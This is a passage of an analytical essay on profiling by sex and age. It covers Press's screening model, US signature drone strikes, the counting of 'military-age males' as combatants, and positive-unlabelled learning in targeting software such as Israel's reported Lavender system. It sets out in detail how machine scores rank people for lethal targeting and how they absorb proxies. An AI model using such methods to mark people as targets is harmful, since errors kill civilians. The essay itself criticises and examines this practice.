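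A low positive predictive value matters less if the programme only produced leads. Of the 500 highest-scoring phones, 21 were already under NSA surveillance, compared with fewer than one expected in a random selection. An analyst with time to look at 500 phones would sensibly choose these. Any harm from flagging the other 479 depends on what the analyst does next and how much the score affects the analyst's judgement.

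### Whom to check first

In *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors* (2009), William Press proved that, under certain assumptions, officials with limited time do no better by checking people in proportion to their risk than by checking them at random.

In Press's model, exactly one person in a population of N is an attacker. Officials know the true probability pᵢ that person i is the attacker. They check one person at a time, picking person i with probability qᵢ, and a check always exposes the attacker. Like guards at an airport, they keep no record of whom they have cleared, so they may check the same innocent person again and again. The attacker keeps passing through until they find him.

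If person i is the attacker, it takes 1/qᵢ checks on average to find him. Averaging over everyone who might be the attacker gives

average checks = Σ pᵢ / qᵢ

With random checks, qᵢ is 1/N for everyone, and the sum is N. With checks in proportion to risk, qᵢ equals pᵢ, so each of the N terms is 1 and the sum is again N. Proportional checks find a high-risk attacker sooner, but they waste so much effort re-checking innocent high-risk people that a low-risk attacker takes far longer to find, which exactly cancels the gain.

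The best rule lies between these two. Giving person i slightly more of the checks lowers the average at a rate of pᵢ/qᵢ². If that rate were higher for one person than for another, moving checks to the first would lower the average further. Under the best rule, the rate is therefore the same for everyone, which makes qᵢ proportional to the square root of pᵢ. Someone with nine times another person's risk should get three times as many checks. Press told Scientific American's *Face Value* that profiling would work better in this weakened form.

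Suppose the territory's million people now include one attacker, and each adult man is nine times as likely to be the attacker as each woman or child. The chance that the attacker is a man is then 75 per cent. The last column of the table shows the chance that guards stop the attacker on a single day, when everyone passes the checkpoint once and the guards can check 100,000 people. That column does not follow Press's model.

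| Rule | Share of checks on men | Average checks to find the attacker | Chance of stopping the attacker that day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 25% | 1,000,000 | 10% |
| Square root of risk | 50% | 750,000 | 17% |
| Proportional to risk | 75% | 1,000,000 | 23% |
| Men only | 100% | No finite average | 30% |

The square-root rule saves a quarter of the checks, but keeping records would save more. Guards who never checked anyone twice would need 500,000 checks on average even if they chose people in random order, and 250,000 if they began with the men. Press calls the strategy of checking each person once, from highest risk to lowest, "authoritarian" because it requires a government to keep track of everyone it has screened.

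The last column supports Meng's (2012) objection to this model in *Enhanced Security Checks at Airports*. An airport attacker intends to board one plane, so guards who miss him will not get another chance. They should minimise the probability that he gets through this time by checking the people with the highest risk. In Meng's example, guards can check 220 of 880 passengers. The attacker gets through 75 per cent of the time under random checks, 34 per cent under the square-root rule and 15 per cent if guards check the 220 riskiest people.

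Meng also found that the average number of checks is an unstable quantity to minimise here. If women and children in the territory carried no risk, proportional checks would all fall on men, and finding the attacker would take 250,000 checks on average. If each woman and child carried any risk above zero, however small, the average would return to a million, because the search would be very long in the rare case where the attacker was one of them.

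Press's result therefore applies best to a long hunt for one person who repeatedly passes through checkpoints and does no harm in the meantime. It does not show that risk estimates are useless in general. Police who stop people in the street, for instance, have many weapons to find, and *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions* reports that they could find almost as many with far fewer frisks if they frisked only people with a high probability of carrying one.

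Press's rule and Meng's alternative both need an accurate risk for each person and treat that risk as fixed. Meng acknowledges that terrorists may game any rule that treats people differently. If the attacker's group works out that guards check only men, it can send a woman, and the 30 per cent chance of stopping the attack falls to zero.

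## Sex and age as grounds for combatant status

When airport guards use sex and age to decide whom to search, a false positive delays a traveller by a few minutes. The United States reportedly used the same two traits in its drone campaign in Pakistan and Yemen, both to choose targets and to decide afterwards whether the dead had been civilians. The government denied part of this, and much of the evidence comes from anonymous officials.

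### Strikes on people nobody had identified

In a personality strike, officials knew whom they were attacking. According to *Military-Age Males in U.S Counterinsurgency and Drone Warfare* (Shoker, 2018), intelligence staff summarised the case against a person on a "baseball card" that went up to the president. Approval usually expired after 60 days. In a signature strike, officials did not know the targets' names. They attacked people whose behaviour or characteristics matched a pattern, or signature, that officials associated with terrorism.

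Zenko's *Targeted Killings and Signature Strikes* dates signature strikes to early 2008, when the Bush administration let drone operators hit convoys that looked like those of fleeing al-Qaeda or Taliban leaders, provided the risk to civilians seemed low. Bush loosened the standard again that summer. One of his officials described the new standard as "If it seemed reasonable, you could hit it." When Obama learned that the CIA was firing at men it could not name, he reportedly replied, "That's not good enough for me." He still let the strikes continue in Pakistan, and authorised them in Yemen in April 2012.

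The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller writes in *'One Hell of a Killing Machine'* (2013) that most American drone attacks were signature strikes. In Opinio Juris' *New Article on the Legality of Signature Strikes* (2012), he cites as evidence a Reuters report that only 8 per cent of 500 "militants" killed between 2008 and 2010 were leaders or organisers whose names the CIA could have known beforehand. This evidence is indirect, because a strike on one named leader can also kill several unnamed men beside him. Heller also cites an American official who said in 2011 that signature strikes had killed twice as many wanted terrorists as personality strikes.

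Signature strikes have killed some real militants. In June 2015, one killed Nasir al-Wuhayshi, al-Qaeda's leader in Yemen, although the CIA did not know he was there, according to a Washington Post story quoted in Roll Call's *Al-Qaeda Leader Killed in Signature-Based Drone Strike* (2015). But this case does not show how many of the other people who matched a signature were not militants.

### Which signatures make someone a lawful target

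The United States did not publish its signatures. ProPublica's *How Does the U.S. Mark Unidentified Men in Pakistan and Yemen* collected examples that mostly anonymous officials had given to reporters. The examples ranged from unknown people assembling a car bomb to "large groups of armed men". Cameron Munter, a former ambassador to Pakistan, said on the record that "the definition is a male between the ages of 20 and 40", though as a diplomat he did not run the strikes. Officials described stricter rules for Yemen that usually required a plot against Americans.

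Under Heller's test, a strike based on a signature is lawful only if the behaviour, if it really happened, would make the person a lawful target, and the attackers had enough evidence that it happened. The table gives his conclusions, as the UCLA International Institute (2013) reported them from a lecture.

| Reported signature | Lawful target? |
|---|---|
| Transporting weapons | Yes, but merely being armed is not enough |
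| Being in a known al-Qaeda compound | Yes, but if civilians mainly use the compound, only while it has a military use |
| "Facilitating" terrorism | It depends. Guiding fighters or supplying ammunition during hostilities counts, but recruiting, fundraising and feeding fighters do not |
| Being a man of military age in an area of known terrorist activity | Never |
| "Consorting" with known militants | Never |
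| Travelling by truck in a group of armed men where al-Qaeda has control | Never |

Someone driving a lorry full of rockets to the front is a lawful target because of what he is doing, regardless of who he is. With a better camera, an analyst could confirm that someone is a 25-year-old man in a district where militants operate, but even perfect evidence of this would not show whether he had anything to do with them.

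Other cases are harder to tell apart from the air. A truck carrying weapons for an armed group may look much like one carrying men who own rifles. In a letter quoted in Common Dreams' *Drone War Doctrine We Still Know Nothing About* (2013), Senator John McCain asked how the administration could be certain it was not killing civilians in areas where "virtually all men, including civilians, carry weapons".

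Heller's second question was hard to answer even for good signatures. He argues that analysts usually have to follow a man over time and combine intercepted calls with human sources to establish that he belongs to an armed group. Yet the strikes mostly hit low- and middle-ranking men whom nobody had investigated closely, often in places where the United States had few sources. An official told the Los Angeles Times in 2010 that the CIA chose people whose "actions over time have made it obvious that they are a threat".

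Even long surveillance can miss people inside a building. In 2015, a strike in Pakistan killed two hostages, the American Warren Weinstein and the Italian Giovanni Lo Porto. Woods (2016), who founded the drone project at the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, notes that the United States had watched the building for "hundreds of hours" without learning that civilians were inside.

### How officials counted the dead

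In May 2012, The New York Times reported that President Obama had embraced a counting method that "in effect counts all military-age males in a strike zone as combatants", unless explicit intelligence proved them innocent after their deaths. ProPublica's *Dissecting Obama's Standard on Drone Strike Deaths* notes that the Times attributed this to "several administration officials". Counterterrorism officials defended the method as simple logic, saying that people in an area of known terrorist activity, or with a senior al-Qaeda figure, were "probably up to no good".

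Other officials objected. The Intercept's *Media Outlets Continue to Describe Unknown Drone Victims as Militants* (2014) quotes one who called the method "guilt by association" and told the Times, "They count the corpses and they're not really sure who they are."

The White House declined to discuss the method on the record with ProPublica, and its press secretary said that the president "goes to extraordinary measures" to avoid civilian casualties. An unnamed official confirmed a narrower version, in which officials assumed that if several men of fighting age were in a house where the United States knew people were making explosives or planning an attack, all of them were involved. The official explained that such groups are paranoid and admit only people they trust.

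That inference is reasonable for a bomb workshop but much weaker for a road or a village, because militants also approach people who are not on their side. Airwars' *Obama drone casualty numbers a fraction of those recorded by the Bureau* (2016) describes the case of Salem bin Ali Jaber, a Yemeni cleric who preached against al-Qaeda in August 2012. Two days later, three strangers came to his village at night and asked for him. He went out to talk to them with his cousin, a policeman, for protection. Missiles killed all five men. Unnamed Yemeni officials said that all the dead were al-Qaeda fighters. The family sued in the United States and offered to drop the case in return for an apology, but the Justice Department refused, and a court dismissed the suit.

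The official denial came four years after the Times story, in the *Summary of Information Regarding U.S. Counterterrorism Strikes Outside Areas of Active Hostilities* (2016) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the American intelligence agencies. A footnote states that men of military age may be non-combatants, and that the government does not consider all such men near a target to be combatants.

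The footnote alone hardly contradicts the Times, whose sources had also described an exception. Another sentence in the summary does so more directly: ODNI counted a death as non-combatant if there was too little evidence to call the person a combatant, whereas the method described in the Times did the opposite. The Times's sources may have been wrong, or the method may have changed by 2016, and ODNI does say that the reviews "have evolved over time". But the administration gave no accounts of individual deaths, as The Intercept's *Obama Administration Finally Releases Its Dubious Drone Death Toll* (2016) notes, so outsiders could not check how it had classified anyone.

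A reader replying to Heller on Opinio Juris' *Signature Strikes* pointed out that a rule for counting the dead is different from a rule for choosing targets, which limits what can be concluded from the Times story. The two are still connected, because counting dead men as combatants by default hides mistakes from the people who approve strikes.

### What the casualty gap can show

ODNI and the Bureau both published figures for strikes outside the main war zones between January 2009 and the end of 2015.

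| | ODNI | Bureau |
|---|---|---|
| Civilians or non-combatants killed | 64–116 | 380–801 |
| Minimum number of people killed | 2,436 | 2,753 |

The Bureau called the two totals "strikingly similar", and Shoker concludes that a small difference in definitions explains much of the disagreement about civilian deaths. On this view, the Bureau and the government counted roughly the same deaths, but the government listed many of the men as combatants.

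Deaths that the government left out altogether could explain the gap as well as relabelling could. The Bureau's minimum for civilians is 316 higher than the government's, and its minimum for everyone killed is 317 higher. This comparison is only suggestive, because the lower ends of two ranges need not describe the same set of deaths. But even the government's maximum total, 2,697, is below the Bureau's minimum, and relabelling cannot explain that.

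Woods names two attacks that seem to be missing from the official count. A cruise missile strike in Yemen in 2009 killed 41 civilians, 22 of them children, and a strike on a tribal meeting in 2011 killed at least 35. Together, these deaths would exceed the official minimum of 64, though not the maximum of 116. A presumption that men are combatants cannot explain why the government would leave out so many children.

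Definitions matter to some extent. According to Shoker, the Bureau treats everyone who does not wield arms as a civilian, which could include an unarmed member of an armed group. ODNI's definition of non-combatants is instead too narrow, because it excludes anyone "targetable in the exercise of U.S. national self-defense", a category that requires neither membership in an armed group nor participation in fighting. ODNI also says that it has intelligence outsiders lack, and that terrorist groups plant false stories in the local press, which some outside counts rely on.

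Perhaps the best evidence against the official total is the Bureau's list of civilians killed in Pakistan under Obama, which had 213 names by July 2016. That is almost twice the government's maximum for all the countries it covered. Some of the 213 may have been militants, but nearly half would have to be for the official maximum to hold, even if no civilians had died in the other countries. The government very probably undercounted civilian deaths, but it is impossible to tell from these totals how much of the undercount, if any, came from a rule about military-age males.

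### The military-age male

The category "military-age male" is much older than drones. In a memoir that Zenko quotes, Colin Powell recalled that American troops in Vietnam shortened it to "MAM". If a helicopter pilot saw a suspicious-looking peasant who might be a MAM, he fired in front of him. If the man moved, the pilot treated this as proof of hostile intent and fired at him. Moving was almost no evidence of hostility, since a farmer would also run from gunfire.

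Zenko observes that American military doctrine does not define "military-age male", and the ages it covers vary with the user. Shoker found that it covered boys and men aged 16 and over. Zenko gives a range of 15 to 70 for compulsory biometric scans in Afghanistan, while Munter's range was 20 to 40.

Crews who had to judge age from video did not reliably apply even the lower age limit. In February 2010, an American strike in Uruzgan, Afghanistan, killed between 15 and 23 civilians. According to the investigation, which Shoker quotes, analysts watching the drone's video reported a possible child, and the pilot replied that the child was helping a military-age male, so "that means he's guilty". The main analyst later told investigators that adolescents were aged 7 to 13 and "in a war situation they're considered dangerous". A major they also interviewed regarded an adolescent as a child and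 not hostile.

Soldiers used the category to decide whom to register as well as whom to shoot. By 2012, the US Army had biometric data on more than 800,000 Afghans. In violent areas, according to press reports that Shoker cites, patrols scanned the irises and fingerprints of all "fighting-age males", sometimes by lining up a village's men beside a mosque or taking men off a bus. One reporter watched a scanner show a rising probability that a goat herder was on a watch list. It never reached 100 per cent, but soldiers took the herder away for questioning. Because patrols scanned mostly men, later searches of the database would mostly match men.

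Shoker interviewed veterans of these wars under pseudonyms. One, Alex, said that "MAM" was a description and "didn't carry a militant meaning". A patrol might radio that a vehicle held three MAMs and a woman, in case the situation turned hostile. Kris, by contrast, said the presence of a man with a gun contributed to his decision to fire in a drone strike.

The category has some military justification. Insurgents wear no uniform, and soldiers who wait to be certain that someone is a fighter may die. Powell mentions a battalion commander who was killed by a sniper while observing military-age males from a helicopter. Alex said that women and children were almost never gunmen, so soldiers accepted more risk from them. Where most fighters are men, a patrol that can watch only some people has good reason to watch the men first.

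A patrol can use a person's sex or age to decide how much evidence it needs before shooting. Alex would not have raised a rifle at a child who ran up, but would have raised it at a man who ignored a shouted order to stop, even though the man might not have heard or understood it. If soldiers held their fire when a woman ignored the same order, they would be using sex in place of some of the evidence about intent.

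The army's experience in Iraq suggests that closer attention to conduct helps. Until 2005, its rules allowed soldiers to shoot members of a declared enemy force, or to shoot in self-defence. A military lawyer wrote that soldiers at checkpoints were too often "shooting the wrong people". Late that year, soldiers were given new rule cards with instructions to identify threats by hostile acts or hostile intent, and to try shouting or flashing a laser first. Shoker reports that military officials credited the change with reducing civilian casualties, though other tactics in Iraq were also changing. She argues that "hostile intent" then became a basis for signature strikes, but a drone crew cannot shout at a man to see how he reacts.

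### Women and children presumed harmless

Leon Panetta, who led the CIA and then the Pentagon under Obama, said that if women and children were in view, "we normally would not take the shot". The same rule reportedly applied to a 2002 strike in Yemen, in which the CIA killed an al-Qaeda planner and five other men in one car while the women of the group were travelling in another. "If the women hadn't gotten into another car, we wouldn't have fired," an American official said.

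This restraint saves lives, including those of men near women. It also makes a group without women easier to attack, even though groups of civilians at work or at a village meeting often include only men.

The effect also appears in estimates of civilian harm made before an attack. International humanitarian law prohibits attacks in which the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. If a known militant is in a house with six unidentified men, a woman and two children, a planner who presumes that the men are fighters will expect three civilian deaths, while one who presumes they are civilians will expect nine. Shoker quotes a former head of the Israeli military's international law division who asked whether he should count a man of combatant age as a civilian at all, and if so, "does he count for more or for less?"

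Casualty reports that mention only "women and children" also leave out civilian men. Iraq Body Count, a group that tallies deaths from the Iraq war, recorded 24,865 civilian deaths in the first two years. Women and children made up almost 20 per cent, so counting only them would have missed about 20,000 deaths.

The assumption that men can look after themselves puts them last in line for evacuation. The political scientist Charli Carpenter asked aid officials about this after the war in Bosnia. One UN representative laughed at the idea of a 20-year-old man who could not defend himself, and said such a man could run away and join the army or the rebels. Joining either would make him a lawful target. At Srebrenica in 1993, a UN general told an official to take no men under sixty. Two years later, Bosnian Serb forces captured the town and killed about 8,000 men and boys.

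The presumption that women are harmless does not protect them from shelling and air attacks. Just Security's *Embedding Gender in International Humanitarian Law* cites a study of the war in Syria between 2011 and 2016, which found that these attacks caused 75 per cent of violent deaths among civilian women and 49 per cent among civilian men. Men died more often from shooting, where the attacker is more likely to have targeted a particular person.

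### What the law says about doubt

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, defines civilians as people who do not belong to any category of combatant. Under Article 50(1), if there is doubt about whether someone is a civilian, "that person shall be considered to be a civilian". The United States has not ratified the treaty, but a scholar quoted in The Intercept's *American Drone Assassinations May Violate International Law, Experts Say* (2015) writes that the provision is generally thought to reflect customary law, which also binds states outside the treaty.

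Civilians lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in hostilities, for example by planting a bomb. Members of an armed group can be attacked at other times too, but lawyers disagree about who counts as a member. The International Committee of the Red Cross would include only people with a "continuous combat function", meaning a lasting role in the fighting. The US Department of Defense's *Law of War Manual* (2015) treats members as lawful targets whatever they normally do, on the grounds that the group can order any of them to fight at any time.

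A cook who belongs to the group is a target under the American view but not under the Red Cross view. A cook who merely works for it is a civilian under both. Richard Armitage, a former deputy secretary of state, expressed this kind of uncertainty about reports of a dozen "insurgents" killed by drones, saying, "They could be insurgents, they could be cooks."

Neither view of membership refers to sex or age. ODNI's examples of evidence are performing soldier-like functions, giving or following orders within the group, and acting in ways that show real integration into it.

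Article 50(1) does not specify how much doubt is enough, and Heller notes that there is no international standard of certainty for attacking unidentified people. In the invented territory of one million people, knowing that someone was an adult man raised the probability that he was a fighter to 12 per cent, which leaves doubt on any sensible reading of the word. Reasonable lawyers could disagree about whether doubt remains if other evidence raises the probability to 90 per cent.

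The Pentagon's 2015 manual held that customary law contained no presumption of civilian status. Its lawyers worried that a presumption might require more certainty than is possible in war, and that fighters would exploit it by hiding among civilians. The Pentagon reversed this position on 31 July 2023. According to the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision*, the new text requires commanders to presume that people are protected from attack "unless the information available at the time indicates" that they are military objectives. Voss (2023), in *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department's Law of War*, calls this a significant change of interpretation but thinks it creates confusion about how to apply the presumption.

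The revision puts the burden of proof on the attacker, the reverse of the counting method described in the Times. A commander could still treat sex and age as part of the "information available", so the revision's effect would depend largely on what else the commander required.

The rule against adverse distinction on grounds such as sex could further restrict the use of sex and age to infer combatant status, if it covers the choice of targets. Just Security's article argues that it does, and that being a "military-aged male" therefore cannot be a proxy for combatant status. The argument for a narrower reading starts with the rule's place in the Geneva Conventions, where it appears in provisions on humane treatment, which do not cover how a commander should recognise an enemy at a distance.

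If only a man's sex and age are known, the dispute makes no difference, because Article 50(1) already protects him. It matters when there is other evidence about him. Suppose a man and a woman both visit a militant's house three times, and a commander treats the visits as enough to attack the man but not the woman. If the rule covers targeting, the commander needs an objective and reasonable justification for the difference. If it does not, the commander needs only enough evidence to remove the doubt about whether the man is a civilian, and his sex may help to remove it.

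## Resemblance to known fighters: machine scores in targeting

An army can let software choose what counts as evidence that someone is a fighter, instead of having a commander choose a sign such as visits to a militant's house. The army supplies files on people it already believes to be fighters, and a program identifies what they have in common and searches for the same features in everyone else. The NSA's SKYNET analysts used seven couriers as the known examples. Officers who spoke to +972 Magazine say that Israel used this method to search most of the population of Gaza.

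### Learning from a list of known members

An ordinary classifier learns from examples of both groups it must tell apart, such as defendants whom the police rearrested and defendants whom they did not. An army has a short list of known fighters but no list of confirmed civilians. The rest of the population is large and contains both civilians and fighters the army has not found. Learning from such data is called positive-unlabelled learning, and the known fighters are the "positives". *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) compares such data to medical records, which list only diagnosed diseases, so a patient with no diagnosis of diabetes may still have it.

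In the simplest method, engineers mark each person as listed or unlisted, where the list contains known members. They then train a model to estimate how likely someone with given features is to be on the list, treating all unlisted people as civilians. The unlisted people with the highest scores are those who most resemble the known members.

This score estimates the chance of being on the list, but the army wants to know the chance of being a member. Let x be a person's features, let y = 1 mean that he is a member, and let s = 1 mean that he is on the list. If the army lists only real members, then

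P(s = 1 | x) = P(s = 1 | y = 1, x) × P(y = 1 | x)

To be on the list, a person must be a member and the army must have found him. The standard assumption is that the listed people are a random sample of all members, so that the army has found the same share, c, of every kind of member. The middle term is then c for everyone, which gives

P(y = 1 | x) = P(s = 1 | x) / c

The invented territory has 30,000 fighters among a million people. If the army has listed a random 3,000 of the fighters, c is 0.1. If 4 per cent of the people with some combination of features are on the list, then 40 per cent of those people are fighters.

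But the army does not know c. A short list could mean that the group is small or that the army has found few of its members, and Bekker and Davis explain that the data alone are not enough to tell which. If the territory had only 15,000 fighters, c would be 0.2, and the same 4 per cent would imply a probability of 20 per cent. The ranking of people would not change, but turning it into probabilities requires an estimate of the armed group's size.

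Some methods estimate c by finding a set of people who are all members, such as the occupants of a barracks, and checking what share of them are on the list. But the army's list is probably most complete for the barracks it knows about.

Testing the model is difficult for the same reason. Suppose a threshold flags 50,000 people in the territory, including two-thirds of the listed fighters whom the engineers held back from training. If the list is a random sample of fighters, the model finds about two-thirds of all fighters. Its positive predictive value is 40 per cent if there are 30,000 fighters but only 20 per cent if there are 15,000. The army has to investigate some of the flagged people separately to find out which figure is correct.

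### Who gets onto the list

The random-sample assumption is "seldom met in practice", according to *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence* (2026). Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018), in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, point out that known cases are often the ones that were easier to find or more obvious. Intelligence files are likely to have this problem, because an army learns about an armed group's members through intercepted calls, informers and captured papers, which reveal some kinds of member far more than others.

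B., the senior Israeli officer, told +972 Magazine that Israel had not routinely tracked junior operatives before the war and so did not know who they were. If he is right, senior men were probably over-represented among the known members, and the software had to find junior fighters by their resemblance to their commanders.

Suppose the territory has 2,000 commanders and 28,000 junior fighters, and the army has listed 1,500 of each. Every few months, 80 per cent of commanders change phones, compared with 10 per cent of both junior fighters and civilian men. On the list, 45 per cent of people change phones this often, 4.5 times the rate among civilian men, so the model will treat frequent phone changes as a strong sign of membership. But they don't help distinguish junior fighters from civilian men, because both groups change phones equally often.

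Engineers can correct for this if they know how likely the army was to list each kind of member. Here they would count each listed junior fighter as about 19 people and each listed commander as 1.3. Bekker and colleagues show that this weighting removes the bias if the listing probabilities are right. Estimating those probabilities from the data requires a further assumption, for example that listing depends on fewer features than membership does. *PUe* (2026) warns that existing methods can produce degenerate estimates, with listing probabilities near one for listed people and near zero for everyone else. An army would need a good idea of which fighters it had missed, which is what it built the software to find out.

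### How a score can learn sex without being given it

Sex and age can dominate a score even if the list is perfectly random and the engineers leave both variables out of the data. All 3,000 listed fighters are adult men, but three-quarters of the population are women and children, so almost any sign of being an adult man will help the model tell listed people from unlisted ones.

Suppose the data contain three such signs: driving at night, phoning building suppliers and belonging to a football chat group. Each sign appears in half of adult men, whether or not they are fighters, and in 5 per cent of women and children. Within each of these two groups, the signs are independent.

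About 31,300 people show all three signs, and all but 94 are adult men. The army has listed 1.2 per cent of this group, compared with 0.06 per cent of people who show none of the signs. A man with all three therefore gets a score more than 20 times as high as a man with none, although each has a 12 per cent chance of being a fighter. The model has learned to identify men by their habits, and it gives men with unusual habits low scores. If most of the listed fighters were young, it would learn the habits of young men in the same way.

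Engineers could avoid much of this by comparing the listed fighters only with other adult men. The three signs would then be equally common in both groups, so the model would give them no weight. But this comparison requires knowing everyone's sex and age, so deleting those columns from the data makes the problem harder to fix.

### What officers said about Lavender

In a February 2023 presentation, the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence division, described a tool for "finding new terrorists" that used positive-unlabelled learning. Human Rights Watch believes this was Lavender or a tool with the same underlying technology. According to +972 Magazine, the officer said his staff rank the results and set the threshold, and that "people of flesh and blood" make the decisions. The Lieber Institute's *Israel's Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology*, by the legal scholar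 Emelie Andersin, describes Lavender as ordinary supervised learning. The difference may be small, since the simplest form of positive-unlabelled learning is an ordinary classifier that treats people not listed as fighters as civilians.

The magazine's sources said that Lavender rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100. The best-known examples of features it may have used come from a 2021 book by Yossi Sariel, who later commanded Unit 8200, but the book does not mention Lavender. Sariel suggested that a "target machine" could raise a person's rating for sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months or changing address often. The officers described errors that suggest Lavender relied heavily on communications. They said it sometimes marked police and civil defence workers, militants' relatives, people with the same name and nickname as a militant, and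 people using a phone that had once belonged to one.

Four of the six officers said that Lavender marked about 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. B. said that this was the peak and that the number changed with the threshold. According to the officers, about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had marked. They found that it had identified Hamas affiliation correctly in 90 per cent of cases, and the army then approved its widespread use. The Guardian reported similar details, but Fortune notes that +972 Magazine had shared its sources' accounts with the newspaper, so the Guardian's report is not independent corroboration.

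Checking a random sample was sensible because it measures the positive predictive value directly. If the sample contained 300 people, sampling error alone would leave the true error rate anywhere from roughly 7 to 14 per cent. Applied to 37,000 people, an error rate of 10 per cent means 3,700 people marked by mistake.

The real error rate could easily have been higher. A sample measures the error rate at one threshold, and B. said the army used a lower one on days when it didn't have enough targets. Affiliation with Hamas is also broader than membership of its military wing, and one source said the training data had included civil defence workers. If the reviewers relied on the same intercepted calls as the software, they may have repeated some of its mistakes.

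Some officers defended the system. B. trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Another source argued that verifying a junior militant was not worth an officer's time in a war. But the army often attacked these men at home, and two sources said it permitted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior target. A mistaken strike could therefore kill a whole household for no military gain, which makes a 10 per cent error rate much more harmful than it sounds.

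The officers' accounts are not fully consistent. One officer, E., said that mass bombing of junior militants happened only in the first week or two and then stopped, mainly to save munitions. The army reportedly approved the automatic use of Lavender's list at about that time. Another source said that tracking of everyone on the list began a few weeks later. The accounts do not establish how many strikes followed from a Lavender score.

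### What a check on sex can catch

According to the sources, the only check required for junior targets was B.'s 20-second check that the person was male. It would catch a phone that a fighter had given to his wife, but B. said that most of Lavender's errors came from phones passed to a son, an older brother or "just a random man".

Suppose software marks 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly, and 30 of those 100 are women. The check removes the women, leaving 70 mistakes among 970 people, so the error rate falls from 10 to 7.2 per cent. If the software has already learned to pick out men, the check removes fewer mistakes. With only 5 women among the 100 mistakes, the error rate falls to about 9.5 per cent.

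A check for a male voice would pass the male police officers, relatives and namesakes that Lavender reportedly marked, as well as boys whose voices had broken. One source said that Lavender marked some minors because operatives were normally over 17, but this was "not a condition".

The women on the list should have made the reviewers suspect that some of the men were not fighters either. If fighters hand their phones to male and female relatives equally often, then 30 women on the list suggest that about 30 men are also there because they were given a fighter's phone. Comparing the voice on the phone with a recording of the fighter would reveal many of these mistakes, though it would take longer and the army would need a recording.

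Even a perfect voice match would establish only whose phone it was. Andersin makes the same point about facial recognition, which Israel reportedly uses at checkpoints in Gaza. It can match a face to a name but cannot determine whether the person is a civilian or a fighter who has surrendered. She also argues that checking only a person's sex can never satisfy the legal duty to distinguish combatants from civilians, even if officers rely on it only occasionally.

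### The Israeli military's reply

The IDF published its fullest reply in June 2024 and last updated it on 19 October 2026. It rejects as "completely false" both the claim that its tools use AI to select targets autonomously and the claim that it uses them to strike targets in violation of international law.

The IDF describes Lavender as a "general-purpose database" that organises and cross-references existing intelligence about operatives in Gaza. It says that staff regularly update the database and verify the data. According to the IDF, Lavender is not a list of confirmed operatives whom the army may attack, and analysts cannot identify someone as a target solely because he is in the database. The IDF also says that the tool gives analysts no intelligence they could not otherwise obtain, and that it makes errors less likely by showing them relevant information.

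The IDF says the Intelligence Directorate's procedures require a trained human analyst to identify every target and an authorised intelligence officer to approve it. An operational commander then decides whether to strike, taking legal and humanitarian considerations into account. The procedures also require an assessment of each strike's expected military advantage and civilian harm. The IDF says it needs such tools because Hamas has tens of thousands of militants and tries to conceal them among civilians.

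Much of the IDF's account is compatible with the officers' accounts, because the IDF mostly describes what its rules require, while the officers describe what they did under pressure to produce more targets. A person can formally make every decision and still contribute almost nothing to it. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, argues that AI gave mass bombing "the appearance of thousands of legally defensible decisions". Other claims conflict, and the army holds most of the records that would settle them.

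| Question | +972 Magazine's sources | IDF | Evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does Lavender rate people? | Yes, from 1 to 100 | It is a database that organises existing intelligence | The software or a copy of its output |
| Did analysts examine each target independently? | For junior targets, they checked only sex | Its procedures require it | Logs of which files analysts opened, and for how long |
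| Did officers assess civilian harm for each strike? | For junior targets, they applied a fixed limit | Its procedures require it | Approval records for strikes on homes |
| How many marked people were not militants? | About 10 per cent | It gives no figure | The hand-checked sample and independent membership records |

The officers have the stronger case on whether Lavender rates people. In the 2023 presentation, the army's own head of AI in Unit 8200 described software that ranks people, which the word "database" does not convey. The IDF could answer this by explaining how that tool differs from Lavender. The public evidence on how carefully analysts reviewed targets consists of six officers' anonymous accounts on one side and an official description of the rules on the other. The accounts are more credible because they are detailed and partly incriminate the officers who gave them, but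 these six may not be typical of everyone who used the system.

### The 2025 casualty figures

A second investigation by the magazine, its sister site Local Call and the Guardian produced a figure that might look like a test of Lavender. +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians* describes a classified Israeli database of 47,653 people whom military intelligence considered active in the armed wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad. In May 2025 the database listed about 8,900 of them as dead, 7,330 certainly and 1,570 probably. Gaza's health ministry had counted 53,000 deaths by then. If that count included all 8,900, about 83 per cent of the dead were not in the database.

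The army confirmed that the database exists. Its first response, in July 2025, did not dispute the figures. Three weeks later, after the Guardian asked about the same data, the army said the figures were "incorrect" and did not reflect the data in its systems, but did not explain further.

Intelligence sources said that the database probably undercounts dead militants, because it omits those the army could not name and people who fought without belonging to either group. Studies suggest that the health ministry's total is also too low, and correcting it would raise the civilian share. In January 2025 the army's outgoing chief of staff put the number of dead militants at 20,000. Even by that count, 62 per cent of the 53,000 people killed would be civilians.

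The sources attributed some of the higher official claims to an older tally, which relied on commanders' reports and did not include names. In one case, a battalion in Rafah killed about 100 Palestinians and recorded them all as "terrorists", although an officer testified that all but two were unarmed. The newer database is better evidence because it links each death recorded as certain to a name and a specific piece of intelligence.

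But the civilian share of deaths does not measure Lavender's accuracy. If every person it marked was a fighter, and each strike on a fighter's home also killed five civilian relatives, 83 per cent of the dead would be civilians even though the software had made no mistakes. If half the people it marked were civilians and the army killed no one else, the software would be less accurate, but the civilian share would be lower, at 50 per cent. The 53,000 also include people killed by ground troops and in attacks on buildings that had nothing to do with Lavender.

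The figures also do not show whether the army used sex or age as a proxy for membership. To establish that, investigators would need to know who the army meant to hit in each strike and why. They could learn more by comparing the 37,000 names that Lavender reportedly marked with the 47,653 in the database. According to the sources, the database came from the armed groups' own documents, so it might be a fairly independent check, though the journalists could not verify those documents.

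### Finding a vehicle and judging its passengers

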